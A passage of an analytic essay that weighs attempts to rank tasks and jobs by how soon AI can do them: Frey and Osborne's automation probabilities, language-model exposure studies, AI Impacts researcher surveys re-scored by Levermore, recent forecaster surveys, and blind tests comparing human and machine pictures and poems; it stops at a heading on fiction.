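Frey and Osborne thought that computers were unlikely to replace people in work of these kinds over the next decade or two.

To turn the bottlenecks into a ranking, they and a group of machine learning researchers first labelled 70 occupations by hand, choosing only those they felt most confident about. For each job, they asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do every task, given enough data. They judged 37 automatable, including cashiers, taxi drivers and technical writers, and the other 33 not automatable, including surgeons, clergy and fashion designers.

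Next they described each occupation with nine numbers from O\*NET, an online database developed for the Department of Labor. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and time spent in cramped spaces represented perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represented creative intelligence. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others represented social intelligence. Most of the numbers show what level of an ability the job requires. O\*NET's examples for manual dexterity are screwing in a light bulb (low), packing oranges quickly (medium) and performing open-heart surgery (high).

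Finally, they trained a classifier, a program that learned from the labelled jobs how the nine numbers relate to the labels, and used it to score 702 occupations. For each occupation, the classifier estimates a quantity f, which tends to be high if the researchers judged jobs with similar numbers automatable and low if they did not. The probability of computerisation is 1/(1 + e^−f), so an f of zero means an even chance. The effect of one number can depend on the others. Originality, for example, might matter a great deal in a job that needs little dexterity and hardly at all in one that needs a lot.

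The researchers had labelled waiters not automatable, but the classifier gave the job a 0.94 probability of being automatable. Frey and Osborne published average scores for groups of occupations, not the nine scores for each one, but waiters could hardly have received such a high probability, against their own label, unless their scores resembled those of jobs the researchers had judged automatable. High-risk occupations averaged 32 for originality, 32 for persuasion and 37 for social perceptiveness, while low-risk ones averaged 51, 48 and 51. For six of the 70 labelled jobs, the classifier's probability fell on the opposite side of 0.5 from the researchers' label. Frey and Osborne meant the method to correct mistaken labels in this way, but for waiters the mistake may have been to assume that nine scores could adequately describe the job.

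The researchers tested the classifier by training it on half of the jobs they had labelled and checking it against the other half, over a hundred random splits. Given one job they had judged automatable and one they had not, it scored the automatable one higher about 89% of the time. This figure measures agreement with the researchers' opinions in 2013. It shows that those opinions were consistent with one another, but it is not evidence that machines would master the jobs in the order the classifier ranked them.

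| Occupation | Label given by hand | Probability of computerisation |
|---|---|---|
| Choreographers | None | 0.004 |
| Music directors and composers | None | 0.015 |
| Fashion designers | Not automatable | 0.021 |
| Writers and authors | None | 0.038 |
| Fine artists | None | 0.042 |
| Software developers (applications) | None | 0.042 |
| Hairdressers | Not automatable | 0.11 |
| Actors | None | 0.37 |
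| Computer programmers | None | 0.48 |
| Dishwashers | Automatable | 0.77 |
| Barbers | None | 0.80 |
| Taxi drivers | Automatable | 0.89 |
| Waiters | Not automatable | 0.94 |
| Telemarketers | None | 0.99 |

The paper's famous result was that occupations scoring above 0.7 accounted for 47% of American employment. Frey and Osborne described these jobs as potentially automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". They did not estimate how many jobs employers would automate, which would also depend on wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public acceptance.

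They did suggest reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with the highest-scoring jobs automated first, which makes the list an ordering. This reading is questionable because a high score means that a job closely resembles those the researchers were sure about, and being sure that something will happen is different from expecting it soon.

On this timeline, computers would first take over most work in transport, offices and factories. Progress would then slow while engineers worked on perception and dexterity, and a second wave would follow once machines had acquired creative and social intelligence. Moravec had placed hand-eye coordination alongside social interaction among the last abilities machines would master, but this timeline puts it earlier and puts creativity last with social intelligence. Although dexterity was expected to slow automation, high-risk occupations averaged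 36 for manual dexterity and low-risk ones 22, presumably because so much factory work needs nimble hands.

The list is reliable at most in broad outline. It is hard to believe that barbers are seven times as likely as hairdressers to lose their work to a machine, or that kindergarten teachers (0.15) are twenty times as exposed as preschool teachers (0.007). The scores also clash with the paper's discussion of programming. Frey and Osborne wrote that software engineers' work "may soon largely be computerisable", because large databases of code might let algorithms learn to write programs. None of the nine numbers measures how much data a job produces, so this argument could not affect the score.

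### The reappraisal of 2023

Ten years later, Frey and Osborne asked in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* whether they had underestimated what machines would soon be able to do. They recalled rating journalists, scientists, software engineers, art directors and architects as low risk. This is broadly accurate, although their original list gave geoscientists and atmospheric scientists a risk above 0.6.

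In 2013 Frey and Osborne had written that to make a subtle joke, a computer would need a store of knowledge as rich as a person's and some way to benchmark subtlety. "We now have both," they wrote in 2023. They also accepted that a machine can potentially do any task that people can do remotely. Travel agents had scored only 0.099 in the original ranking, but Frey and Osborne now expected them to vanish, along with telemarketers and call-centre operators. They still kept all three bottlenecks, partly for new reasons.

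For social intelligence, the new reason was that language models have no bodies. As machines take over more of what people do on screens, Frey and Osborne expected presence and trust built face to face to become more valuable. If everyone's love letters are written by chatbots, for example, the first date matters more. They expected firms to automate transactional dealings and leave long relationships to people. Amazon, for instance, was using AI to squeeze its smaller suppliers while keeping human account managers for brands such as Nestlé. This is plausible, but it no longer depends on machines lacking social skill, since a customer may insist on meeting a person even when a machine would negotiate just as well.

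On creativity, they argued that generative models recombine existing work. Mixing Mozart with Schubert won't produce Arvo Pärt, and no analysis of impressionist paintings would have led Marcel Duchamp to *Fountain*, a porcelain urinal he presented as art. They asked what prompt could have produced it. A game has a score to maximise, but nobody can say in advance what to optimise for something entirely new. They therefore expected AI to be better at sequels than at new narratives, and thought it might write another Batman plot but not *The Seventh Seal*.

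The argument has some force against the claim that machines can do everything artists do, but it is a much weaker defence of the 2013 ranking, which was about occupations. Most human artists would fail its standard of radical originality. Hardly any art director or graphic designer has invented an art form, and employers don't expect them to. Frey and Osborne themselves wrote that language models compete "with average human talent rather than with superstars". Most people in any occupation are closer to the average than to Duchamp, so a bottleneck that protects only radical originality protects very few jobs.

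Frey and Osborne's reasons for expecting physical work to resist automation had also changed. In 2013 they mostly cited robots' limited ability to see and grasp. By 2023 they put more weight on the harm mistakes can cause. Nobody can undo a fatal crash the way a student can correct an invented reference in an essay, and driving involves too many rare events for the training data to cover. In *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets* (Frey, 2023), Osborne says "we can't accept mistakes". He and Frey expected automation to stay mainly in structured places such as warehouses, where engineers can simplify the surroundings. This argument combines limits on what machines can do with limits on what the public will tolerate, and only the first bears on how hard the task is.

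Frey and Osborne also doubted that making language models larger would improve them much further. They thought the upper bound might not be far above the models of the time, because developers had already used so much of the available text and the web was filling with low-quality machine output. GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and it was unclear who would pay for its successors. They noted that many people expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to falter by about 2025. Their shorter article that October, *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI* (Frey and Osborne, 2023), added the cost of energy to these obstacles.

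Developers have made their models much more capable since then, so the forecast was a poor guide to the next few years. It is harder to call it false, because Frey and Osborne made it conditional on the absence of "major breakthroughs" without saying what would count as one. They also did not offer a new percentage. Frey told Meyer (2023), in the interview *‘Generative AI is not yet an automation technology’*, that the bottlenecks would not last indefinitely but remained relevant.

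### Exposure to language models

In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues drew up new rankings by scoring individual tasks. They counted a task as exposed if a language model, alone or with software built around it, could at least halve the time a person takes without lowering the quality. Human raters and GPT-4 both applied this test to tasks from O\*NET. The researchers estimated that about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed.

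The result nearly reversed the older ranking. The human raters put writers, translators and public relations specialists among the most exposed occupations, whereas in 2013 these had scored 0.038, 0.38 and 0.18. Dishwashers and short-order cooks, which had scored 0.77 and 0.94 in 2013, had no exposed tasks. Frey and Osborne had expected computers to replace mainly low-wage, low-skill workers, but exposure to language models tends to be higher in better-paid jobs.

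The two lists concern different machines. The 2013 list covered all computer-controlled equipment, including robots, while the 2023 list covered language models, which cannot wash dishes. Dishwashing ranked differently because people had a different technology in mind when they asked which jobs were at risk, not because the work had become harder. A ranking of this sort is only as good as the guess behind it about which technology will advance next.

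Records of use avoid some of this guesswork. In early 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, matched conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks and published the results as the *Anthropic Economic Index*. Computer and mathematical work made up about 37% of the conversations, followed by arts and media with about 10%. The 2013 ranking had put most jobs in both fields near the safe end. The shares partly reflect Claude's customers, many of whom are programmers. The records also don't show whether Claude did a task well, or whether the person could have left it to the machine.

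### What a job description leaves out

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, used a survey in which individual workers reported their own tasks, so they did not have to assume that everyone in an occupation does much the same work. They estimated that 9% of US jobs were at high risk, where Frey and Osborne had found 47%. Many people in occupations rated as high-risk spent part of their time on tasks that machines did badly.

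Jobs also change while keeping their names. Autor and colleagues concluded that their model could explain 60% of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998, and that almost half of this came from changes within occupations whose titles had stayed the same. Atalay, Phongthiengtham and Sotelo (2017) still judged that there was little evidence on how the content of occupations had changed, although case studies had found considerable changes in individual occupations. A ranking based on the job descriptions of 2010 may therefore be wrong about a job in 2026 simply because the job has changed.

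Another problem with using the O\*NET scales to predict what will be hard for machines is that they measure how much skill a person needs. According to Moravec's paradox, tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines. Changing a light bulb is at the bottom of the dexterity scale because almost anyone can do it, but a robot that has to find an unfamiliar lamp in a cluttered living room faces most of the problems that Frey and Osborne listed as unsolved.

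Exposure also does not mean replacement. A worker who finishes an exposed task in half the time may produce twice as much, use the saved time for something else, or lose the job, and the exposure score is the same in each case. Frey and Osborne cited an experiment in which programmers with access to GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant, finished a task 56% faster, with the largest gains among the less experienced. They expected generative AI to affect writers and designers much as Uber had affected taxi drivers. Satellite navigation had made knowledge of a city's streets less valuable, so more people could do the work. When Uber entered a city, drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10%, but the number of jobs did not fall.

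Splitting occupations into tasks, as Eloundou and colleagues did, addresses some of these problems but does not account for the redesign of work. Autor and colleagues had already noted that cash machines replaced many of bank tellers' functions, though the machines could not verify a signature or chat while counting out money. Frey and Osborne made the same point against economists who count automatable tasks, using the example of lamplighters. Lamplighters carried torches and ladders round American towns to light the gas lamps, so anyone listing their tasks would have said that automating the job required a robot that could carry a ladder and climb a lamppost. Instead, towns installed electric lights with individual switches that even children could work on their way to school. Later, operators controlled the lights from substations, and demand for lamplighters collapsed.

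The example also weakens the 2013 ranking, even though Frey and Osborne tried to allow for simplified tasks when they labelled jobs. It limits the use of employment figures as evidence about any ordering of abilities. Lamplighting disappeared as an occupation long before any machine could climb a ladder, so its loss doesn't show that machines had mastered lamplighters' abilities.

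## Surveys that asked AI researchers to date each task

Asking people who build AI systems when a machine will be able to do a task is simpler than inferring what machines can do from job descriptions and employment figures. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey conducted in May and June 2016 that covered 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, ran the survey again in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The predicted dates put the tasks in order from earliest to latest, and enough time has passed to check many of the dates from 2016.

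### The respondents and the questions

The first survey went to researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 replied. Each dated only some of the tasks, so some tasks had as few as 24 answers. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents. In 2023 the organisers invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of two, and 2,778 people took part, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The list had grown to 39 tasks, with about 250 estimates for each.

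In 2023, 15% of the people invited answered, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says about 10% is normal for a survey sent to 20,000 people. It also says the organisers paid respondents, kept the invitation vague so that it would not attract people with a particular opinion, and tested the questions by having people explain aloud how they understood them. Women answered at about two-thirds of the overall rate, and people who had studied in Asia answered slightly less often than others. These imbalances are too small to change the dates much.

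The organisers counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not it would choose to. This definition excludes price, law and demand, so it is closer to difficulty than any measure economists can take from payroll data. However, feasibility is hard to judge when no laboratory has tried the task. The list included the video game Angry Birds, which few large laboratories have much reason to spend a year on.

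The organisers asked half of the respondents when each task would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half how likely it was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two questions should produce the same forecast, but people usually give more cautious answers to the second. In 2016, the median respondent to the first question gave a machine an even chance of writing a top-40 song within ten years, while the median respondent to the second put the chance at 27.5%.

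To combine the answers, the organisers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three estimates, giving that person's probability for every future year, and then averaged the curves. The pooled date for a task is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. The average includes answers to both kinds of question, so the pooled date falls between the dates that each kind would give alone.

The wording of the question can change the order of the tasks as well as their dates, because it doesn't shift every date by the same amount. Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, compared the two versions for ten of the 2016 tasks. Asking for probabilities gave a later date for five tasks, the same date for three and an earlier date for two.

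### What researchers expected in 2016

Levermore also judged whether machines had mastered each of the 32 tasks by February 2023. Twelve of the tasks are listed here, with the median year given by respondents who were asked to name one.

| Task | Years from 2016 to an even chance | Met by February 2023, according to Levermore? |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | Yes |
| Beat people at Angry Birds | 4 | No |
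| Beat people at StarCraft, a war game | 5 | No |
| Fold laundry as well as people | 5.5 | No |
| Get high marks for a high-school essay | 7 | No |
| Write good Python code | 10 | Yes |
| Transcribe speech as well as people | 10 | Yes |
| Create a top-40 song | 10 | No |
| Beat a person in a 5 km race, on two legs | 10 | No |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 30 | No |
| Win the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 35 | No |
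| Find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 50 | No |

The pooled dates in the 2017 paper are slightly later than those implied by the medians in the table. The pooled date for the essay is 2026 rather than 2023, and for the bestseller it is 2049 rather than 2046.

AI researchers expected machines to master some creative tasks sooner than others. They expected a hit song in ten years, and gave the same estimate for a fake Taylor Swift song that would pass as hers, as well as for transcription, simple programming and a running robot. Of the creative tasks, only the bestselling novel was among those they expected to take longest. The organisers did not ask for reasons, so it is unclear whether respondents thought a novel was harder because it is longer or because it needs more understanding of people. Success with a hit song or a bestselling novel also depends on sales, so a machine could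 fail with a very good novel that nobody buys, or succeed with a poor song that reaches the charts because people are curious about it.

The ranking is also nearly the reverse of Moravec's. He expected machines to master theorem proving fairly early and locomotion and hand-eye coordination among the last, whereas these researchers expected machines to fold laundry 44 years before proving important theorems. The two theorem-proving tasks are not quite comparable, because Moravec was thinking of programs that search for proofs of given statements, and the survey task includes finding statements worth proving. Still, researchers who knew about Moravec's paradox had evidently not concluded that machines would master housework late.

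The AI researchers also estimated when machines would be able to do four jobs. The pooled dates were 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail staff and 2053 for surgeons. They placed their own job much later, with estimates ranging from 80 years away among those who had studied in Europe to 124 among those who had studied in North America. Yet respondents as a whole gave an even chance that within 45 years machines would do every task, which must include AI research, better and more cheaply than people. Tegmark's critical sea level depends on when machines can design AI, and the survey's two estimates of that date are incompatible.

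### Scoring the forecasts

Levermore compared what machines could do in February 2023 with what the researchers had forecast for the first five and a half years, allowing a year for a laboratory to build a system. He judged that machines had mastered 10 of the 32 tasks, and was 90% confident that the true number was between 7 and 15. By his estimate the researchers had expected about nine, which is a very good forecast of the overall pace.

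He then calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where an outcome counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Respondents had given only three points for each task, so Levermore rounded down. If they gave a task a 10% chance after five years and a 50% chance after ten, he counted it as 10%. This is harsh on the researchers, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow:

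- Poker had a 90% forecast and machines had mastered it, which adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01.
- Seven tasks had 50% forecasts. Each adds 0.25 whatever happened.
- The other 24 had forecasts of 10% or less. At 10%, a task that machines had not mastered adds 0.01, and one that they had mastered adds 0.81. There were six of the latter.

The total is about 6.8, and dividing by 32 gives a score of 0.21. A forecaster who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. Levermore also tried multiplying the length of every forecast by 1.5, which raised the score to about 0.27, and dividing it by 1.5, which raised the score to 0.29. He concluded that the researchers had judged the pace about right.

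Those two variations change the dates but keep the tasks in the same order, so they do not test the ordering. To test it, Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks. Laundry might receive the forecast for the Putnam, for example. The shuffled list has the same dates and is therefore as optimistic as the original, and it loses only the information about which tasks are harder. The score rose to 0.31, which Levermore took as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would advance fastest.

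The researchers' advantage is smaller than he thought, because he shuffled the forecasts only once and happened to get a bad score. There are few enough distinct probabilities to calculate the score for every shuffle, and the average is about 0.27. About 5% of shuffles match or beat the researchers if the four forecasts below 10% are counted as 0%, and about 11% do if they are counted as 10%. The researchers compare even less favorably with someone who knew only that machines would master about nine of the tasks and so gave each task a 28% chance. That person would have scored 0.22.

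The researchers' mistakes had a pattern. Of the seven tasks with even odds, machines had mastered grouping unfamiliar objects, sorting long lists and answering factual questions. They had not mastered laundry, StarCraft, Angry Birds or learning Atari games in 20 minutes. The six tasks that machines mastered against the odds were:

- transcribing speech
- writing Python
- answering open-ended factual questions
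- answering questions that have no settled answer
- explaining their moves in a game
- making a video from a photograph

Levermore concluded that AI had advanced faster than the researchers expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

One development, the large language model, accounts for most of those six successes. Forecasts for related tasks tend to be right or wrong together, so the 32 tasks provide much less evidence than 32 independent tests would. To avoid these errors, a researcher in 2016 would almost certainly have had to foresee language models, and that would have been enough to get nearly the whole list right.

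### The concordance of twelve tasks

The Brier score depends on both the order and the dates, whereas concordance measures only the order. Levermore recorded whether machines had mastered each task but not when, so a pair is usable only if machines had mastered exactly one of its two tasks. Machines had mastered three of the twelve tasks in the table and not the other nine, which makes 27 usable pairs.

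Four of those pairs drop out because both tasks had the same forecast of ten years. The predicted order was right for 15 of the remaining 23, a concordance of 0.65. Nine of those 15 involve poker, which came first, as expected. The other six pair Python or transcription with the novel, the Putnam or the theorems. All eight failures occurred because machines learned to write Python and transcribe speech before they mastered Angry Birds, StarCraft, laundry or the school essay.

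Across all 32 tasks, 105 pairs are in the predicted order and 57 are in the reverse order, which gives the same proportion as these twelve tasks, 0.65. Another 58 pairs are tied, because 15 of the 32 tasks had a median of exactly ten years. People who are unsure seem to choose round numbers, so the survey does not rank nearly half of its tasks against each other.

Some of the verdicts are open to dispute. Three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Levermore ruled that no machine could get high marks for a school essay, and many people would have disagreed. Programs had also beaten professional StarCraft players by then, but not while playing from a video of the screen, which the survey's task required. Counting either task as mastered raises the concordance, because the researchers had given both early dates.

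Mathematics could lower it again. Even in 2023, respondents thought AI was 22 years away from proving theorems publishable in top journals, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* revisits its author's January 2026 prediction that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, with AI proving dozens of obscure theorems, the author had decided that the prediction was wrong, but then found on checking that the case was more ambiguous. Whether AI can do the theorem task is therefore uncertain, but a system that comes close should find an undergraduate contest such as the Putnam much easier.

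The next table shows the concordance under different verdicts. The last three rows show what it would be if machines mastered the extra tasks between February 2023 and late 2026. Pairs in which machines mastered both tasks during that period do not count, because their order would depend on exact dates.

| Verdicts | Pairs in predicted order | Pairs reversed | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levermore's, February 2023 | 15 | 8 | 0.65 |
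| The essay also met by then | 19 | 9 | 0.68 |
| StarCraft also met by then | 21 | 7 | 0.75 |
| The essay and StarCraft both met by then | 24 | 7 | 0.77 |
| Those two, and the Putnam met since | 25 | 12 | 0.68 |
| Those two, and the Putnam and theorems met since | 24 | 17 | 0.59 |
| All of those, and laundry and the 5 km race met since | 27 | 15 | 0.64 |

The two mathematical tasks affect the result so much because the researchers expected machines to master them last. If machines have mastered both, each forms a reversed pair with every task that machines still cannot do, including Angry Birds, which the researchers expected to take four years. Also counting the top-40 song as mastered would only move the result from 0.59 to 0.60. Counting the robot tasks as mastered would change it more, because that would remove some of the reversed pairs.

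Every row is above 0.5, so the ranking was probably better than guesswork. But changing the verdicts on just four tasks can move it from fairly good to barely better than chance, so anyone who wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing the verdicts. The pairs also overlap heavily. Poker alone accounts for seven to nine of the successes, depending on the row, and people could have guessed without a survey that a computer would find poker easier than writing a bestselling novel.

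### Forecasts that moved the wrong way

In 2019, a different team surveyed 296 researchers, including some who had answered in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that these researchers expected many of the tasks sooner than respondents had in 2016. In the later AI Impacts surveys, however, Grace and colleagues found that forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later since 2016 and only three had moved earlier. Forecasts for automating the work of truck drivers, retail staff and surgeons also moved later.

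This shift happened while researchers' forecasts for AI as a whole were moving earlier. It may partly come from changes to the questions, since AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* mentions a small number of them after 2016. It probably also reflects justified disappointment, at least in driving and robotics, where several of the first predicted dates had arrived before a machine could do the task. Between 2022 and 2023, in the months after ChatGPT appeared, the forecasts for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average change of one year.

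Respondents also gave future dates for things that machines could arguably already do. The organisers kept every task from the 2016 survey, whether or not they thought machines had mastered it. In October 2023 they still asked when a machine would write simple Python code or win at poker, eight months after Levermore had counted both as done. Some respondents may not have known about work outside their own field, or may have applied a stricter standard.

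The pooling method adds to the problem. The organisers fitted gamma curves, which cover only times after the survey, so a task can never receive a date in the past. Suppose a respondent believes a machine can already do a task but, allowing for error, gives a 90% chance that it will be feasible within ten years. On the simplest gamma curve, with a constant chance per year, that answer implies an even chance after about three years. The pooled forecast then comes out as 2026, although the respondent meant "now". This compresses the early end of the ranking, placing tasks that machines can already do next to tasks they are only close to doing.

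A stranger result concerns the end of the ranking. The organisers asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be little or no later than the date for tasks.

| Survey | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
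|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

In both questions, the organisers told respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore jobs such as jury service in which being human is an advantage. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) nonetheless explains the gap by saying that the forecast for occupations requires economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents may have thought about deployment anyway, since it is hard to imagine all work ending without also imagining employers, unions and customers.

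Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before answering about all occupations, people had to estimate when four particular jobs would be automated, then name a job they thought would be among the last. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job they can imagine will probably give a later date than someone who has been thinking about tasks in general.

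If a change of wording can move a forecast by 70 years, the dates for distant events are close to meaningless. The order of the tasks is more reliable, because everyone dated them in the same format. But comparisons between a task and a job are unreliable. The pooled forecasts put the job of surgeon four years after the task of writing a bestselling novel, which is weak evidence about whether surgery or fiction is harder for a machine.

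### The 2024 survey and more recent forecasters

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, some from people invited by mistake. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the results, reports that the forecast date for machines being able to do every task had moved five years earlier since 2023, to 2042. Most of the change since 2016 came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The forecast had hardly moved in the six years before that.

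The organisers think that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where the survey finds its respondents. This matters more for the ranking of tasks than it did in 2016, when the strongest systems mostly appeared in published papers and academics who read them knew roughly what the best laboratories could do. Because the survey defines "feasible" by reference to the best-resourced laboratories, many respondents now have to make estimates about work they cannot see.

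Professional and amateur forecasters have this problem less, since they mostly predict results on public tests. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. Its spring 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, included a question about software that used the time horizon calculated by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the best system completes 80% of the time. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April.

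All three groups expected it to roughly double by the end of the year, with median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. They disagreed far more about when it would reach eight hours, with medians of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, and at that rate the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. For it to take until 2030, progress would have to slow sharply in January 2027, as soon as the period of the first forecast ended. The public's answers imply that it would almost stop. A slowdown is possible, but nothing in the forecasts explains why it would begin then. People seem instead to extend the recent trend when asked about this year and to rely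 on a general sense of difficulty when asked about later years.

Even short-range forecasts have aged quickly. *Hurtling through 2026* gives a mid-January forecast of the time horizon that AI systems would reach that year at a 50% success rate, which its author thought clearly too conservative by early March. The Forecasting Research Institute's respondents were still filling in their answers on 8 May when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's new model, to its results. In 2016 researchers had underestimated progress on text and code and overestimated it on games and robots. Ten years later, a specialist still underestimated progress on software, though it had far more data than any other area of AI.

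## Blind comparisons of human and machine art, music and writing

The 2016 survey's questions about a hit song and a bestselling novel measured success by sales. Psychologists and computer scientists have mostly used blind comparisons, in which judges rate works or guess whether a human or a machine made them, without being told which.

Some of these experiments test whether people can tell which works a machine made, and others test which works people prefer. People can prefer a machine's work even when it is recognisable, as van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues found in *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025). They paired 50 lesser-known works by famous painters with pictures in similar styles from DALL·E 2, an early image generator from OpenAI. One group of 127 people chose the picture they liked more in each pair, and they favoured the machine's. Another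 137 people tried to identify the machine's picture, and did so more often than chance. The machine pictures that the first group liked most also tended to be the ones that the second group identified most easily. However, each picture was only 200 pixels square, too small to show much fine detail.

### Pictures

In the autumn of 2024, Scott Alexander ran the largest test of this kind on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He posted 50 pictures and asked readers which ones a person had made. *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* gives the results for about 11,000 people. The median score was 60%. Professional artists averaged 66%, and five people got 49 pictures right.

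Most participants judged by style, tending to attribute nineteenth-century scenes to humans and digital illustrations to machines, although Alexander had warned them that every style included both. They took every Impressionist picture for human work except a village scene by Gauguin, which was the only one painted by a human.

Alexander also asked participants for their favourite picture. The two most popular were both AI-generated, even among the 1,278 people who said they loathed AI art, and he concluded that this group preferred it too. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gives a fuller count, which shows that he overstated the result. Of the people most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, compared with 60% of those who liked it most. AI pictures made up 52% of the set, so the hostile group chose them slightly less often than chance would predict.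 A few very popular AI pictures can top the list even when most of a group chooses human art.

Machine art is harder to identify when it closely matches the human art beside it. Huang, Shen and Gan (2026), in *Judging AI-generated paintings*, used the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 to make counterparts of six paintings, with the same subject, layout and style as the originals. In March 2025 they asked 356 people which picture in each pair was AI-generated, and 54.9% of the answers were right. For two of the pairs, 60% and 67% of people chose the real painting. Guessing would have split the answers about evenly, so these viewers must have noticed something and misinterpreted it. More training did not reliably help, since only the group with some background in art did better than chance.

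In all these tests the machine imitated existing art. Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*, tested invention instead. They gave 27 visual artists and 26 other people a series of abstract shapes and asked them to imagine pictures based on the shapes and draw one. An older version of Stable Diffusion worked from the same shapes, sometimes with a human participant's idea in its instructions. Then 255 people rated the drawings for originality, vividness and other qualities without knowing who or what had made them.

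The human raters put the artists first and the non-artists second. The machine with a human idea came third, but the gap between it and the non-artists could have been chance. The machine without one came clearly last. Rondini and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4o rate the drawings. It put the same group last but made little distinction between the other three. This is consistent with Boden's prediction that machines would be worse at judging ideas than at producing them.

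Judges also value different things in different traditions. In *Dual-pathway processing of AI-generated Chinese ink painting*, viewers who did not know the source rated the machine's paintings highly for expressiveness, whether or not they were experts, but lower for cultural authenticity. Chance is an accepted part of how ink spreads on paper, which may make a machine's accidents easier to admire there than in a portrait.

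### Poetry

For *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had ChatGPT-3.5 imitate well-known poets from Chaucer to Sylvia Plath. According to Smithsonian magazine, 1,634 people each read five poems by one poet and five imitations. They correctly judged whether a poem was human or AI-written about 46.6% of the time, and called the imitations human more often than the real poems. Chance cannot explain a score that far below 50% across more than 16,000 judgements.

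Porter and Machery thought that inexperienced readers of poetry found the imitations easier to follow because they were simpler, and mistook the difficulty of the real poems for a machine's incoherence. In a second experiment, readers who did not know who or what had written the poems rated the imitations higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, replied with *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). Both findings could be right, since people who seldom read poetry may well prefer a banal poem in a steady rhythm to one by T. S. Eliot.

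Newer experiments have produced similar scores from much smaller samples. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) compared 18 poems by a machine persona called Naomi Efron with 20 by established poets. Fifty humanities students and graduates judged the human poems to be human work 54% of the time and the machine poems 52% of the time. They made only 150 judgements about each group of poems, so the experiment could have missed a real gap of ten percentage points.

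In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 judges who knew English poetry correctly identified about 45% of the machine's poems and 42.5% of the human ones. The paper concludes that generative AI has achieved "absolute stylistic balance" with human poets, a strong conclusion to draw from 16 people and 80 readings of human poems.

Low scores like these predate modern language models. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a paper on Czech poetry, lists several earlier experiments in English. In 2017, readers misjudged 48.6% of the human poems and 53.8% of the poems Hopkins and Kiela generated with a small neural network. A year later, readers did little better with verse by a program called Deepspeare.

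| Experiment | Source of the machine's poems | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Hopkins and Kiela, 2017 | Small neural network | About 49% |
| Deepspeare, 2018 | Small neural network | 53% |
| Porter and Machery, 2024 | ChatGPT-3.5 | 46.6% |
| *Creating a digital poet*, 2026 | The "Naomi Efron" persona | 51% |
| *Characterizing Human-Likeness*, 2026 | Generative AI | About 45% |

The table shows no trend, although the systems improved greatly between the first row and the last. Readers' accuracy was already close to chance in 2017, so the test could not measure later progress. Passing it shows that a machine has produced some short poems that could be by a person, but not that the poems are good, since many people write poor ones.

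### Fiction

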